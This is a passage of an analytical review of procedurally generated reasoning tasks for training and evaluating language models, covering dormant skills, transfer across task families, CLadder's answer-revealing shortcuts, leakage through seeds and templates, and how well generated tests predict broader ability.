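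The strongest evidence for dormant skills comes from an experiment with no maths problems in its training prompts. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of Olmo 2 that initially scored 20.5% on held-out problems. Each training prompt included instructions to solve a maths problem, show the reasoning and put the final number on a marked line, but had random tokens in place of the question. The rewards were also random. After 500 training steps, accuracy rose to as much as 68.5%. Training on random tokens without the instructions produced a very different result.

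This training could not have taught the model which mathematical steps are correct, so the model must already have been able to solve many of the problems. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of reasoning from that of layout, because the instruction required both. It does show that the effect isn't limited to models suspected of memorising MATH-500, and Llama 3.1 8B followed the same pattern.

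Contamination could explain why Qwen gained so much more than Llama on MATH after training on Reasoning Gym tasks. It is a poor explanation for the gains on freshly generated algebra problems. It is more plausible that training taught the model the expected layout or drew out skills it already had. Reasoning Gym compares each trained model only with the untrained one, so its results can't show how much of the 29-point gain in algebra came from practising algorithms. Researchers could measure the effects of layout and existing skills by training another copy of the model on the same tasks with random rewards or rewards for layout alone.

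### Harder problems, combined skills and new strategies

Sun and colleagues designed OMEGA to show what kind of generalisation such training produces. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 1,000 problems at a time and tested it on three kinds of new problem.

In the first split, the test problems need the same method as the training problems but are harder. In zebra puzzles, the solver works out who has what from a list of clues. After training on the two easiest levels, the model improved from 30% by 61 points on those levels and by 53 points on harder ones. Transfer was weaker in geometry, where accuracy rose by 31 points on the training levels and 8 points on harder ones. Transfer also weakened as the gap in difficulty grew. For greatest common divisors, training on levels 1 and 2 raised accuracy on level 3 from 6% to 10%. Accuracy on level 5 stayed at 3%, even when training covered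 levels 1 to 4.

The second split tests combinations of two skills that the model has practised separately. The model often learned each skill well. For example, its accuracy on problems about rotating polygons rose nearly 70 points from 13%. But most combinations improved by about 6 points or less, and problems that combined common divisors with polynomial roots didn't improve at all. The two best pairs gained 7.5 and 15 points. When Sun and colleagues replaced one skill in these pairs with a related one, the gain shrank considerably, and replacing both often cancelled or reversed it. Better layout would have helped whichever skills the model practised, so these two gains probably reflect what it learned.

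In the third split, the practised method no longer works. One of the training problems is to solve

−36x³ + 272x² − 412x − 240 = 0.

The model can list the possible rational roots and test them, which leads to 5, 3 and −4/9. A test problem looks similar:

x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0.

The only possible rational roots are ±1, ±2 and ±4, and none of them works. The solver has to notice that substituting x = t − 2/t turns the equation into t⁵ − 32/t⁵ = 4, which is a quadratic in t⁵. One solution is t⁵ = 8, which gives x = ⁵√8 − ⁵√4, about 0.196.

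Accuracy on such problems mostly stayed near zero. The one notable improvement, of 10 points, came from easy variants that the old method could still solve. On matrix rank problems, training raised accuracy on the familiar type by 56 points but lowered it on the new type from 70% to 40%.

What training rewards helps explain why the gains shrink from the first split to the third. In the first, training rewards the method that the test requires. In the second, it rewards each skill separately but never the step that combines them. In the third, it rewards a method that is useless on the test, so the model may become more likely to use that method there, as seems to have happened with matrix rank. Sun and colleagues suspect that training makes the model fit the patterns of each skill too closely.

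The three splits aren't directly comparable, though, because the later ones also contain problems that are very hard for a model of this size. A model that makes partial progress but never completes a solution still scores zero.

Later results on combinations are more encouraging. *CrossEnv* (2026) trained agents with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on tasks that span several environments. All three got better at tasks that combined familiar environments in new ways. The results may differ from OMEGA's because these agents practised combining environments during training, while OMEGA's model practised each skill alone, but the tasks are also very different.

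### How much reaches outside benchmarks?

Training on *ArgGYM* raised Qwen3.5-4B's success rate on held-out problems from 20.4% to 53.3%. The gain was almost as large on combinations of task and level that were not in its training (29.6 points) and on levels beyond any it was trained on (32.2 points). Success rose from 24.4% to 80.0% on tasks that involve changing an argument, but only from 16.4% to 26.6% on tasks that involve analysing one.

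The effects on 13 outside benchmarks were far smaller, ranging from −0.8 to +5.4 points. Scores rose by 1.1 points on BoardgameQA and 1.4 points on LogicNMR, which state rules and exceptions explicitly, much as *ArgGYM* does. The model already scored above 92% on both, so it had little room to improve. Its scores did not change on two other tests of reasoning with exceptions or new evidence, and it lost 6.3 points on one type of question about priorities. Results on GSM8K and MATH-500 changed by less than a point.

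The three largest gains came from the benchmarks with the longest answers, where the untrained model often ran out of space:

| Benchmark | Gain | Answers cut off, before and after training | Gain where neither answer was cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 5.4 points | 6.6% and 1.5% | 1.9 points |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 5.3 points | 13.5% and 6.6% | 2.1 points |
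| BBEH (varied reasoning tasks) | 2.6 points | 11.6% and 7.1% | 1.1 points |

Much of the improvement therefore came from finishing in time, which isn't evidence of better knowledge of science. The remaining gains on GPQA Diamond and BBEH are too small to distinguish from zero. All the results come from a single training run, so another might give a somewhat different pattern.

In *TRON*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) built 520 generators of visual problems, such as charts, mazes and geometric figures, and trained three models on the problems. Average scores on ten outside benchmarks rose by 2.6 points for Qwen3-VL-4B, 2.5 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 3.1 for MiMo-VL-7B. Every model improved on every benchmark, so chance is an unlikely explanation, though better answer layout could still account for part of the gain.

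They also trained five specialists from Qwen3-VL-4B, each on one kind of problem. The specialist whose training images most resembled those in the benchmark came first on only one of the ten benchmarks. On ChartQA Pro, a test about charts, the chart and diagram specialist scored slightly below the original model, while the mathematics and spatial specialists scored slightly above it. On MathVerse, a test of visual mathematics, the mathematics specialist lost 1.9 points and the chart and diagram specialist gained 1.5.

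Yang and colleagues conclude that transfer depends more on the underlying capability than on what the problem looks like. For example, MathVerse often leaves information out of the text, so the model has to read the figure, which the diagram specialist had practised. This explanation is reasonable, but they worked out which capability each benchmark needs after seeing the results. The mathematics specialist's 20-point gain on mazes is less striking than it sounds. The maze scores are consistent with a test of only 30 problems, so the gain would be six mazes, compared with about five for the spatial specialist.

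### Do more task families bring broader transfer?

The most direct evidence that training on some kinds of task improves others comes from Zeng and colleagues, who wrote 400 problem generators for RLVE and set 50 aside at random for testing. They trained each of four models separately on 1, 4, 16 and 256 of the remaining generators, with each larger set containing all the smaller ones and the training otherwise identical. For all four models, accuracy on problems from the 50 unseen generators rose with each larger set. A single generator can produce unlimited problems, so a larger supply of data doesn't explain the improvement.

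It is less clear that the models acquired a more general skill. A held-out family is more likely to closely resemble one of 256 training families than one of four, so wider coverage alone could raise the scores even if the models never learned to handle unfamiliar tasks. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to hold out whole domains while varying the number of training families.

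The results on outside benchmarks are more convincing. Zeng and colleagues started with ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small model that had already trained on about 136,000 problems for more than 20,000 GPU-hours, until it stopped improving. Training it on all 400 generators raised its average score on six mathematics, programming and logic benchmarks by 3.37 points. More training on the original problems added only 0.49 points, despite using over three times as much computing power. The earlier reinforcement learning had presumably already taught the model to format its answers and brought out its easily accessible skills, so these probably don't explain the gain from new kinds of problem.

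That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of families, because RLVE also adjusts the difficulty. Each generator starts at its easiest level and adds a harder one when the model solves 90% of the problems at the current hardest level. This maintains a supply of problems that the model solves only some of the time, which are the only ones GRPO can learn from. When Zeng and colleagues trained models on the same 256 generators with a fixed range of difficulty, the models did worse. They point out that earlier collections, such as the logic-puzzle suite Enigmata, used a fixed range. Comparing RLVE with those collections would therefore mix the effects of variety and difficulty.

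Liu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *SynLogic*, tested whether a new domain adds anything to an existing mixture. They first trained models on 35 kinds of logic task alone. Qwen2.5-32B rose from 68.6% to 82.0% on MATH-500 without any mathematics in this stage of its training, which they interpreted as transfer from logic to mathematics. But much of the gain may be skill that the base model already had. The standard instruction-tuned version of the same model scores 82.2%, and training with random rewards also raised MATH-500 scores in the Qwen2.5 family.

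Their second experiment controls for this better. They trained two copies of Qwen2.5-32B for the same number of steps, one on mathematics and programming and the other on those two plus logic:

| Benchmark | Mathematics and programming | With logic added | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBEH (varied reasoning tasks) | 18.5 | 28.6 | +10.1 |
| KOR-Bench (logic) | 58.6 | 65.0 | +6.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 55.2 | 57.5 | +2.3 |
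| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 34.5 | 35.8 | +1.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 39.5 | 40.7 | +1.2 |

Both copies had practised giving answers that a program could check, so layout and dormant skills should explain less of the difference between them. Adding logic helped most on the tests closest to it. Some of the training tasks came from BBEH and KOR-Bench, so the model had practised several of the same task families, although Liu and colleagues found no identical problems. The smaller gains on science, mathematics and programming are better evidence of broad transfer, but a repeat of the experiment might not reproduce them. Adding logic at least didn't lower the mathematics and programming scores, even though it took up part of the training.

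The number of families only partly determines how much training transfers. In TRON, the model trained on all five kinds of problem had the highest average, 55.2%, compared with 54.6% for the best specialist (a model trained on one kind) and 52.6% before training. But among the specialists, more generators did not reliably mean more transfer. The one trained on 30 generators of counting problems gained 1.4 points on average, while the one trained on 104 generators of pattern and logic problems gained 0.2.

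## Can a model learn the generator instead of the skill?

After training on enough problems from one generator, a model can score well on new problems from it by using regularities that have little to do with the skill. Clarke and colleagues demonstrated this with CLadder, a popular generator of questions about cause and effect. Four small models that had scored 52–64% rose above 94% after training on its published examples, and a much simpler program reached 87%. Clarke and colleagues argue that leading commercial models probably do well on CLadder for the same reason. That is possible, but the evidence is weak, and some of the study's own results count against it.

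### What can leak?

A new seed protects against only some kinds of leakage:

| What has leaked | What a model can learn from it | Does a new seed help? |
|---|---|---|
| An instance | The answer to that problem | Yes, if the family is large |
| A seed | The same answer, if someone runs the generator with that seed | Yes, if the family is large |
| A template | The fixed wording, and which numbers usually decide the answer | No |
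| The generator's code, or many instances from it | How the program draws values and computes answers, including its bugs | No |
| The task type, through similar problems from other sources | How to handle problems of that type | No |

A small family soon runs out of new instances. CLadder, for example, can produce only 74 different questions of one type with its standard settings, so a new batch of that type will probably repeat published ones.

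Generating new instances with new seeds doesn't fix a leaked template, because a model that has learned to add A and C in every cooking problem will still get most of them right. The generator's code contains other information a model could exploit, such as the range of each number and how often each answer occurs. A model can also learn these regularities from a large sample of instances, without seeing the code.

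A whole task type can leak into training without anyone copying a question or a template. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a way to select pretraining text using a classifier that learns to recognise the documents most similar to a benchmark's examples. By default, the method keeps only the top-scoring 10% of the text. Reinforcement learning on generated puzzles can also give a model practice at the type of task researchers later test it on.

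This last kind of leakage is hard to separate from ordinary learning. A model that has practised on hundreds of planning generators and then solves problems from a new one may have learned to plan. The practice is a problem mainly when researchers compare that model with one that has not practised.

### How CLadder gives answers away

Jin and colleagues released CLadder in 2023 to test formal causal reasoning, which means working out the effect of an action from a diagram of causes and a list of probabilities. The generator picks one of ten question types, a causal graph and some probabilities, and turns them into a short story with a yes-or-no question. The questions cover which events go together, what would happen if somebody intervened, and what would have happened if the past had been different.

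Other researchers have used CLadder's data in more than 20 evaluations. Jin and colleagues interpreted their results cautiously, but later papers have treated high scores as evidence that language models can reason about causes.

Clarke and colleagues found a shortcut for questions about the average treatment effect, the difference that an action makes across a whole population. The shortcut is to compare the first two probabilities in the question. For example, if 40% of patients recover without a drug and 65% recover with it, and the question is whether the drug raises the chance of recovery, the comparison gives the answer "yes". When they plotted these two probabilities for each question, the comparison separated the "yes" answers from the "no" answers almost perfectly, even though some questions contained as many as seven probabilities. Questions about the effect on people who received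 the treatment had a very similar pattern.

Comparing the two numbers is the correct method if nothing influences both who takes the drug and who recovers. It can fail if something does. Imagine that half of the patients are severely ill, and that doctors give the drug to 80% of them but to only 20% of the mildly ill:

| Patients | Recover without the drug | Recover with the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 80% | 90% |
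| Severely ill | 30% | 40% |
| Everyone, as observed | 70% | 50% |

The drug helps both groups by 10 points, but the people who take it recover less often because most of them are severely ill. To find the drug's effect, we have to keep the mix of patients the same in both cases:

P(recovery | do(drug)) = Σₛ P(recovery | drug, s) · P(s),

where s is the severity of the illness and "do" means that somebody gives the drug to everyone. This comes to 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 40 = 65% with the drug, and the same calculation gives 55% without it. A model that only compared 50% with 70% would wrongly answer that the drug does harm. A generator with plenty of cases like this would punish the shortcut, but in CLadder the quick comparison and the correct method almost always agree.

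The generator's code contains further giveaways. One question type concerns two independent causes of the same event. The answer is always "no" when the question asks whether one cause affects the other, and always "yes" when it asks whether one does *not* affect the other. The question also includes a correlation, but the generator never uses it to compute the answer. A model could therefore answer these questions correctly by checking for the word "not", without understanding causation.

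The stories can also reveal the answer. In the easy version of the published data, the effects in each ordinary story always run in the same direction, so a model can often answer correctly just by recognising the story. The hard version reverses the directions.

### What simpler programs can learn

To find out how far such patterns go, Clarke and colleagues generated 9,866 new questions and trained a random forest on them. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, which here sorted questions by simple features, including the length of the text, the first, second and last probabilities, whether the first was larger than the second, and whether words such as "not" or "increase" appeared. The forest was right on 87% of the questions held back from training.

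Clarke and colleagues also trained four language models with 3 to 32 billion parameters that had probably not seen CLadder. After training on 2,000 of the published examples, all four scored above 80% on the new questions, and after 16,000 they scored above 94%. The training rewarded only the final answer, so it didn't teach the models to write out their reasoning. The models improved at about the same rate regardless of size, which Clarke and colleagues consider a sign that the models were learning superficial patterns.

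An earlier check had suggested that CLadder was fairly safe. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans*, trained simple classifiers to predict the answers in 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. Most of the classifiers used only the words and pairs of words in each question, and the rest used measures of readability. To compare benchmarks with different numbers of options, they used Cohen's kappa:

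κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where Pₒ is the classifier's accuracy and Pₑ is the accuracy expected by chance. On a balanced yes-or-no test, 60% accuracy gives a kappa of 0.2, which they took as the threshold for a detectable pattern. Nine of the 19 benchmarks passed it, and two had values consistently above 0.6. According to Clarke and colleagues, CLadder was among the least exploitable.

The two findings are compatible because a classifier that counts words can detect "40%" and "65%" but cannot compare them, while the random forest had that comparison as a feature. A benchmark that passes one such check is therefore safe only from the shortcuts that the classifier could learn.

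Pacchiardi and colleagues also tested whether language models use these patterns. They compared each model's accuracy on questions that the classifier had predicted correctly with its accuracy on the rest. Models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer tended to do better on the predictable questions, though the statistical evidence was only moderate. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that the predictable questions may have been easier for other reasons.

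### Questions with parts removed

Clarke and colleagues tested leading commercial models after removing information that formal causal reasoning requires. Deleting the background, the description of the causal graph, or both lowered the accuracy of five models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Without the graph, nobody can prove which calculation is right, so the researchers conclude that the models were not doing formal causal reasoning.

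The small drop shows that most CLadder questions don't require the graph. It is weaker evidence of what a model does when the graph is there. Suppose a statistician knows only that 40% of patients recover without a drug and 65% recover with it, and must say "yes" or "no" when asked whether the drug helps. "Yes" is the sensible guess, and in CLadder it will nearly always be right. The remaining probabilities may also hint at the missing graph. If a question gives separate recovery rates for mild and severe cases, a careful reader can guess that severity matters.

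Clarke and colleagues also removed the first probability, the second probability, or all of them. They expected accuracy to fall to 50%, but it stayed 11 to 21 points above that.

For the two milder versions, the expected score from guessing is above 50%. If a question depends on which of two numbers is larger, the remaining number still helps. A reader who sees that 80% of patients recover with the drug should guess that the missing figure is lower. If both numbers are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 100%, guessing this way gives the right answer 75% of the time, without any knowledge of CLadder.

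Removing every number is a better test, but some answers don't depend on the numbers. The questions about two independent causes make up 4.4% of the set, so a model that got all of these right and guessed the rest would score about 52%. In some other questions, the graph alone shows no effect, and everyday knowledge may help with some stories. These cues can explain part of the remaining accuracy, and patterns learned from CLadder could explain another part, but the experiment doesn't separate them.

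Clarke and colleagues removed one token at a time from questions about the overall probability of an event. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly in all 100 attempts, but almost never after they removed "hard" from "hard-working". It answered a nearly identical question correctly only 8% of the time, and removing any one of several unimportant tokens raised this to nearly 100%.

A model with a reliable method would not behave like this. But these questions require a weighted average, which a model has to estimate if it answers without working through the steps. Small changes in wording could then change its answer when two options are close. GPT-5.2 scored 74.9% on this question type without reasoning and 99.1% with it, so the brittleness is probably weak evidence about the reasoning mode.

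### Do leading models use CLadder's shortcuts?

Clarke and colleagues think commercial models have probably trained on CLadder data, since many copies are available online. Newer models' higher scores on CLadder can't show this, because newer models do better on most tests. Another paper they cite gives more specific evidence: it reports that OpenAI's o4-mini sometimes produced CLadder-style text without being prompted to.

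If these models had learned the generator's patterns, they should do best where the patterns are simplest. The table compares the random forest with OLMo 3.1 32B, one of the models that had probably not seen CLadder, and with two OpenAI models in reasoning mode. The figures are accuracy in per cent:

| Question type | Random forest | OLMo 3.1 32B before training on CLadder | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
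| Average treatment effect | 96.8 | 97.3 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| Effect on those treated | 99.0 | 47.5 | 88.6 | 88.6 |
| Two independent causes | 100.0 | 50.0 | 58.6 | 94.5 |
| Adjusting for a confounder | 62.2 | 51.4 | 93.2 | 92.4 |
| What would have happened, given fixed rules | 48.6 | 63.2 | 88.9 | 94.0 |
| All ten types | 86.8 | 63.9 | 91.7 | 94.7 |

The language models' scores don't fit the shortcut explanation well. A model could answer every question about two independent causes by checking for the word "not", yet GPT-5.2 scored only 58.6% on them, and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol scored 69.7%. On the questions about fixed rules, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 scored about 90%, while the random forest did no better than guessing. The features that Clarke and colleagues gave the random forest therefore can't explain the language models' success on those questions, although the language models might have found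 subtler patterns.

OLMo's 97.3% on average treatment effect questions also shows that a model can learn to compare the two numbers without any exposure to CLadder. A high score on such questions is therefore poor evidence of exposure.

Switching on reasoning raised GPT-5.5's overall score from 81.4% to 94.7%, and GPT-5.2's from 76.3% to 91.7%. The small models learned to reach 94% without any intermediate reasoning, so a model that had learned the same patterns should not need much. The gain suggests that the commercial models were calculating something, though they may have done so without using the graph.

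GPT-5.5 can't have relied only on remembering which answer goes with which story. On the published data, it scored 94.2% on the easy version and 94.5% on the hard version, where the stories' effects run the other way. It also scored 95.2% on a set in which causes have effects that defy common sense.

The study therefore shows that a program can score highly on CLadder without formal causal reasoning, so a high score is not enough to demonstrate that skill. It doesn't show that the commercial models lack the skill, or that they learned CLadder's patterns in training. Questions like the drug example, where the shortcut and the correct method give different answers, would be a more direct test. A model that compared the first two numbers would get nearly all of them wrong, while one that adjusted for severity would get them right.

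### The conflicting results on CounterBench

A skill should also carry over to another test, but Clarke and colleagues report that it didn't. They used the benchmark from Chen, Singh and colleagues' *CounterBench*, which has 1,200 questions about chains of events with made-up names such as "Ziklo". A typical question states that one event causes a second, which causes a third, and so on, then asks whether the last event would occur if the first had not. Every commercial model that Clarke and colleagues tested scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, about the same as guessing. GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 50.3%, 44 points below its result on CLadder.

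*The Illusion of What If* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of open-ended "what if" questions, reports much higher CounterBench scores for six leading models, from 76.7% to 85.7%, with GPT-5.5 at 83.6%. These models can evidently solve most CounterBench questions under some conditions, so the scores near 50% are not a reliable measure of their ability.

The prompt may explain part of the difference. Clarke and colleagues asked for a one-word answer, which leaves an ordinary model no room to work through the problem. When Chen and colleagues replaced a plain prompt with one that guided the model through the causal graph, GPT-4o's score rose from 52.8% to 75.8% and DeepSeek-V3's from 51.9% to 74.2%. But a reasoning model should still be able to work through the problem before giving a one-word answer, so the limit doesn't easily explain GPT-5.5's score of 50.3%.

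The wording of the questions could explain more. In CounterBench, an event happens only if its listed causes do, but the sample questions that Chen and colleagues print don't state this rule. In ordinary English, "X causes Y" doesn't rule out other causes of Y. A careful reader might want to reply "not necessarily" and, if allowed only "yes" or "no", might give the same answer every time.

In each category, half the correct answers are "yes" and half are "no", so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. GPT-4o mini did this in four of the five categories when Chen and colleagues tested it with the plain prompt. If the commercial models in the later study did the same, their scores would reflect a disagreement about the rules rather than an inability to follow a chain of causes. Counting how often each model answered "yes" would help settle this.

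The random forest scored 79.1% on CounterBench, well above every commercial model that Clarke and colleagues tested. The questions contain no probabilities, so it had little to use except their length and the presence of certain words. The wording evidently still predicted many of the answers, even though they were balanced within each category. Oddly, the random forest scored only 48.6% on CLadder's own questions about fixed rules, which are the type most similar to CounterBench's.

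This result also weakens the claim that leading models learned CLadder's patterns. The small models, each trained on 4,000 CLadder examples, scored between 59.2% and 71.5% on CounterBench. If the commercial models had learned the same patterns, they should have gained a similar advantage. Clarke and colleagues infer that the commercial models use different features from the random forest and the trained models.

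### Secret generators, simple baselines and missing information

Clarke and colleagues suggest making a generator so realistic that any pattern in it also holds in the world, but they doubt this is feasible without using real systems to produce the data. Another option they suggest is to keep both the generator and its output secret, as some evaluations of statistical methods for causal inference have done.

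Keeping a generator secret makes it harder for developers to train on it, deliberately or by accident. A model can still find shortcuts on its own, as OLMo apparently did with the two-number comparison. Secrecy also can't show whether a model has been trained on similar public tasks, and it prevents outsiders from finding bugs like those Sileo and colleagues found by reading the code of public generators.

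Their third suggestion is to compare language models with a simpler program trained on the public data. This takes little effort and would have exposed CLadder's weakness early. If a random forest scores 87%, a language model's 90% is not impressive by itself. But a simple baseline can miss shortcuts its features don't cover, as happened in the earlier check of CLadder. It also can't show whether a language model uses the shortcuts the baseline finds.

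Removing information from questions helps researchers find which parts of a question affect a model's answers, but it can't distinguish a learned pattern from a sensible guess, especially if the model has to answer "yes" or "no". Allowing "the information is insufficient" as an answer would make the results easier to interpret. A model that understood the problem could then decline to answer, though a guess might still only reflect a tendency to be helpful.

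### Public seeds against private seeds

Researchers can also look for leakage by publishing some seeds and keeping others private. A model that has trained on the published instances should do better on them than on private ones of the same difficulty. An experiment using PARAMETR-Bench, a set of four generated physics tasks, is designed to test whether this works. The benchmark's creator has published one set of seeds and the data they produce, hoping that future models will train on them.

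Four models completed the public and private tasks in May 2026. Their results provide a baseline, but the more important comparison requires later models whose training data include the published files.

The experiment may be too small to detect a modest leak. Each set has four seeds for each of the four tasks, or 16 instances. Suppose scores on different instances of the same task have a standard deviation of 20 points. The difference between the two sets then has a standard error of 20 × √(1/16 + 1/16), or about 7 points, so even a 10-point leak could look like chance. Each run produces about 1,900 pass-or-fail judgements, but these come from the same 16 instances, so they are far from independent.

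More seeds would solve that problem, but the comparison would still miss leakage of anything more general than individual instances. If a model learns the generator's patterns from the public data, it improves on the private seeds as well, and the gap disappears. The small models in the CLadder study trained on published examples and still scored above 94% on new ones. GPT-5.5 scored 94.1–95.2% on the published questions and 94.7% on the new ones. The similar scores make memorised answers an unlikely explanation for its success, but they don't show whether it learned to reason about causes or only learned the patterns in CLadder's questions.

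### Training every model before the test

Hardt's remedy is to give every model the same practice before a test, and generators can supply the practice problems. For tests without training data, *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* describes a version that uses reinforcement learning at test time. Where model rankings on two tests already agreed, as they did on GSM8K and a variant of it, they still agreed after this practice.

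CLadder shows a limit of giving models equal practice before comparing them. The four small models differed by up to 12 points before they trained on it, and all scored above 94% after 16,000 examples. Practice made the comparison fairer in one sense, but it also taught every model enough about the generator to do well without necessarily learning to reason about causes. If the test questions come from the generator a model practised on, its score can't show whether it learned to reason about causes or only learned the generator.

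Researchers can get better evidence by training models on one generator and testing them on another that requires the same skill but has different regularities. CounterBench could have been this second test for the models trained on CLadder, but the random forest's 79.1% suggests that the two tests share some shortcuts.

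## How far can generated tasks stand for the work people want done?

Generated tasks can stand for work that has clear rules and checkable results, if the test includes enough different task families. They are a poor substitute for work that depends on judgement or has unclear goals. Scores on one kind of test help predict scores on others when the models differ a lot in strength, but they help much less in choosing between leading models or deciding whether a model is good enough for a particular job.

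A test may cover a domain too narrowly because it samples too few task families, or because some kinds of task are hard to generate at all.

### A thousand instances of ten families

Suppose a planning test has F task families with n instances each, and researchers want to know a model's average success rate in planning as a whole. If the families are a random sample of all planning tasks, the variance of the mean score is

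Var(mean) = σ_B²/F + σ_W²/(F·n).

Here σ_B² measures how much the model's success rate varies from one family to another, and σ_W² is the average variance within a family, where the model solves some instances and fails others. Adding instances shrinks only the second term.

Take a model with a mean score of 0.5 and a between-family standard deviation of 0.25. A pass-or-fail score with a mean of 0.5 has a total variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The between-family part is 0.25² = 0.0625, which leaves 0.1875 within families. The standard errors are then:

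| Families | Instances in each | Total instances | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.079 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.029 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.016 |

With ten families, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 32% to 68%, and even unlimited instances would hardly narrow it. A hundred families give about 44% to 56% with a tenth as many instances. For the same reason, 50 variants of one problem in GSM-Symbolic gave researchers much less information than 50 different problems would. On these assumptions, a test with four puzzles, like Apple's, would have a standard error of at least 12.5 points as a measure of general reasoning.

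Comparing two models takes fewer families, because a family that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other. If the two models' family scores have a correlation of 0.8, the difference between their averages over ten large families has a standard error of about 5 points, compared with about 11 if the scores were uncorrelated.

The formula leaves out an error that may be larger, which comes from how designers choose families. They don't draw them at random, since nobody has a list of all planning tasks. They write the ones they think of and know how to program, and the mix affects the average. A model that scores 80% on scheduling problems and 40% on finding routes will average 70% on a library with three scheduling generators for every route generator, and 50% on a library with the opposite mix. Families by the same designer may also resemble one another, in which case ten of them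 provide less information than ten independent ones.

### What a program can't mark

The cook's generator supplies the steps, their times and the rule about order. Someone planning a real dinner has to work out the steps, guess how long they take in an unfamiliar kitchen, and decide whether a simpler dish would do. The generated tasks leave out these judgments because the generator can't compute the right answers to them.

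Selection also happens within formal tasks. *Mystery Game Puzzles*, a generated benchmark from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, plays random rounds of an undisclosed game up to the middle and keeps only the positions with a single best next move. This makes marking easy, but it removes every position where several moves are reasonable and the player has to weigh one plan against another.

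Designers can make generated tasks somewhat messier, such as by adding irrelevant details or leaving out information, but they still have to know the correct response. This can be difficult, as the dispute over GSM-NoOp's irrelevant statements showed.

All this would matter less if performance on formal tasks reliably predicted performance on the rest.

### Do scores on one kind of task predict scores on another?

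Researchers have looked for such a link using factor analysis, a statistical method that tries to explain many test scores with a few hidden quantities. In its simplest form, it treats model m's score on test j as

xⱼ(m) = aⱼ + λⱼ · g(m) + eⱼ(m),

where aⱼ is the average score on the test, g(m) is the model's general level, λⱼ is how strongly the test depends on that level, and eⱼ(m) is whatever remains. If g accounts for most of the variation, a few tests are enough to predict the others.

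A language model's performance on some tasks often predicts its performance on others. *Observational Scaling Laws* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analysed about 100 models and found that a few dimensions explained most of the differences in their benchmark scores. Scores on ordinary benchmarks also predicted how well models such as GPT-4 would perform as agents.

A strong general factor doesn't show that the tests draw on one underlying skill. Larger models usually train on more text of every kind, so they may improve at chemistry and at planning for separate reasons. Correlations also shrink when the models are close in strength. Suppose test scores and job performance correlate at 0.9 across all models. Among leading models, if the standard deviation of test scores is a fifth as large and the relationship is otherwise the same, the correlation would be about 0.38.

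*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested prediction across domains less directly. A language model read full transcripts of two models correctly solving the same easy problem and picked the model that seemed more capable. The researchers used these verdicts to predict each model's ability on harder problems, sometimes in a different domain. The table gives the mean squared error of these predictions, so lower is better. The baseline assumes that every new model is as capable as the average model from the previous half-year.

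| Ability predicted | From transcripts in the same domain | From coding or cybersecurity transcripts | From mathematics or science transcripts | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.14 | 0.35 | 1.59–2.52 | 2.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.94–1.16 | 1.39 |
| Mathematics | 0.42 | 0.08–0.31 | – | 1.32 |
| Science | 0.21 | 0.08–0.31 | – | 0.65 |

Coding and cybersecurity transcripts, which mostly record an agent using tools over many steps, predicted mathematics and science ability about as well as transcripts from those subjects did. Transcripts from mathematics and science did not predict coding or cybersecurity ability significantly better than the baseline.

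I doubt the result shows that agentic skill includes mathematical skill but not the other way round, because correlation is symmetric. If models that are good at coding are also good at mathematics, mathematical ability should predict coding ability roughly as well as the reverse. The asymmetry more likely comes from how much the transcripts reveal. Even for predicting mathematics, the verdicts on mathematics transcripts were not significantly better than the baseline. Correct solutions to an easy equation may look much the same from any model, whereas an agent's transcript shows what it chose to inspect and how it recovered from mistakes.

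The evidence is also indirect for generated tests, because the problems came from benchmarks such as SWE-bench and AIME and the predictions used transcripts instead of scores. It covers only 16 target models. Still, it suggests that designers could learn more from generated tasks if they recorded many steps of work as well as the final answer.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues introduced the ADeLe method in 2025 to explain why a score on one test does or doesn't predict a score on another. A language model rates each question on 18 scales, using written criteria for each level from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more (very high demand). The scales cover kinds of reasoning, fields of knowledge and features such as how unusual the question is. Researchers can then find the level on each scale at which the model being tested starts to fail, and compare these levels with the demands of a new task.

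Designers could use such ratings to find gaps in a library of generators. The cooking problem would rate above zero for logical and quantitative reasoning but close to zero for understanding other people or for practical knowledge of cooking, and generating a thousand more instances wouldn't change that. If a job rates high on a scale where every generated task rates near zero, the test can't be used to predict how well a model would do that part of the job. But the ratings depend on a language model's judgement, and they can reveal gaps only on the scales the designers chose.

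### gg-bench: games that a language model invents

Writing families by hand is slow, so Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, asked OpenAI's o1 to write 1,000 rulebooks for turn-based two-player games. The model then wrote the code for each game and a description of the moves. This cost $1,162. In one of the games, Prime Claim, players take turns claiming whole numbers from 1 to 25. A prime adds its own value to the player's score. A composite number does too, but it also gives the opponent the sum of its factors.

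Games have no answer key, so the benchmark, gg-bench, scores a language model by its average win rate against an opponent. For each game, Verma and colleagues trained a small program as the opponent by reinforcement learning, having it play against itself for a million steps. When choosing a move in the test, the program also simulates 100 ways the game could continue. The language model reads the rules, the current position and the list of legal moves, and plays 30 matches of each game.

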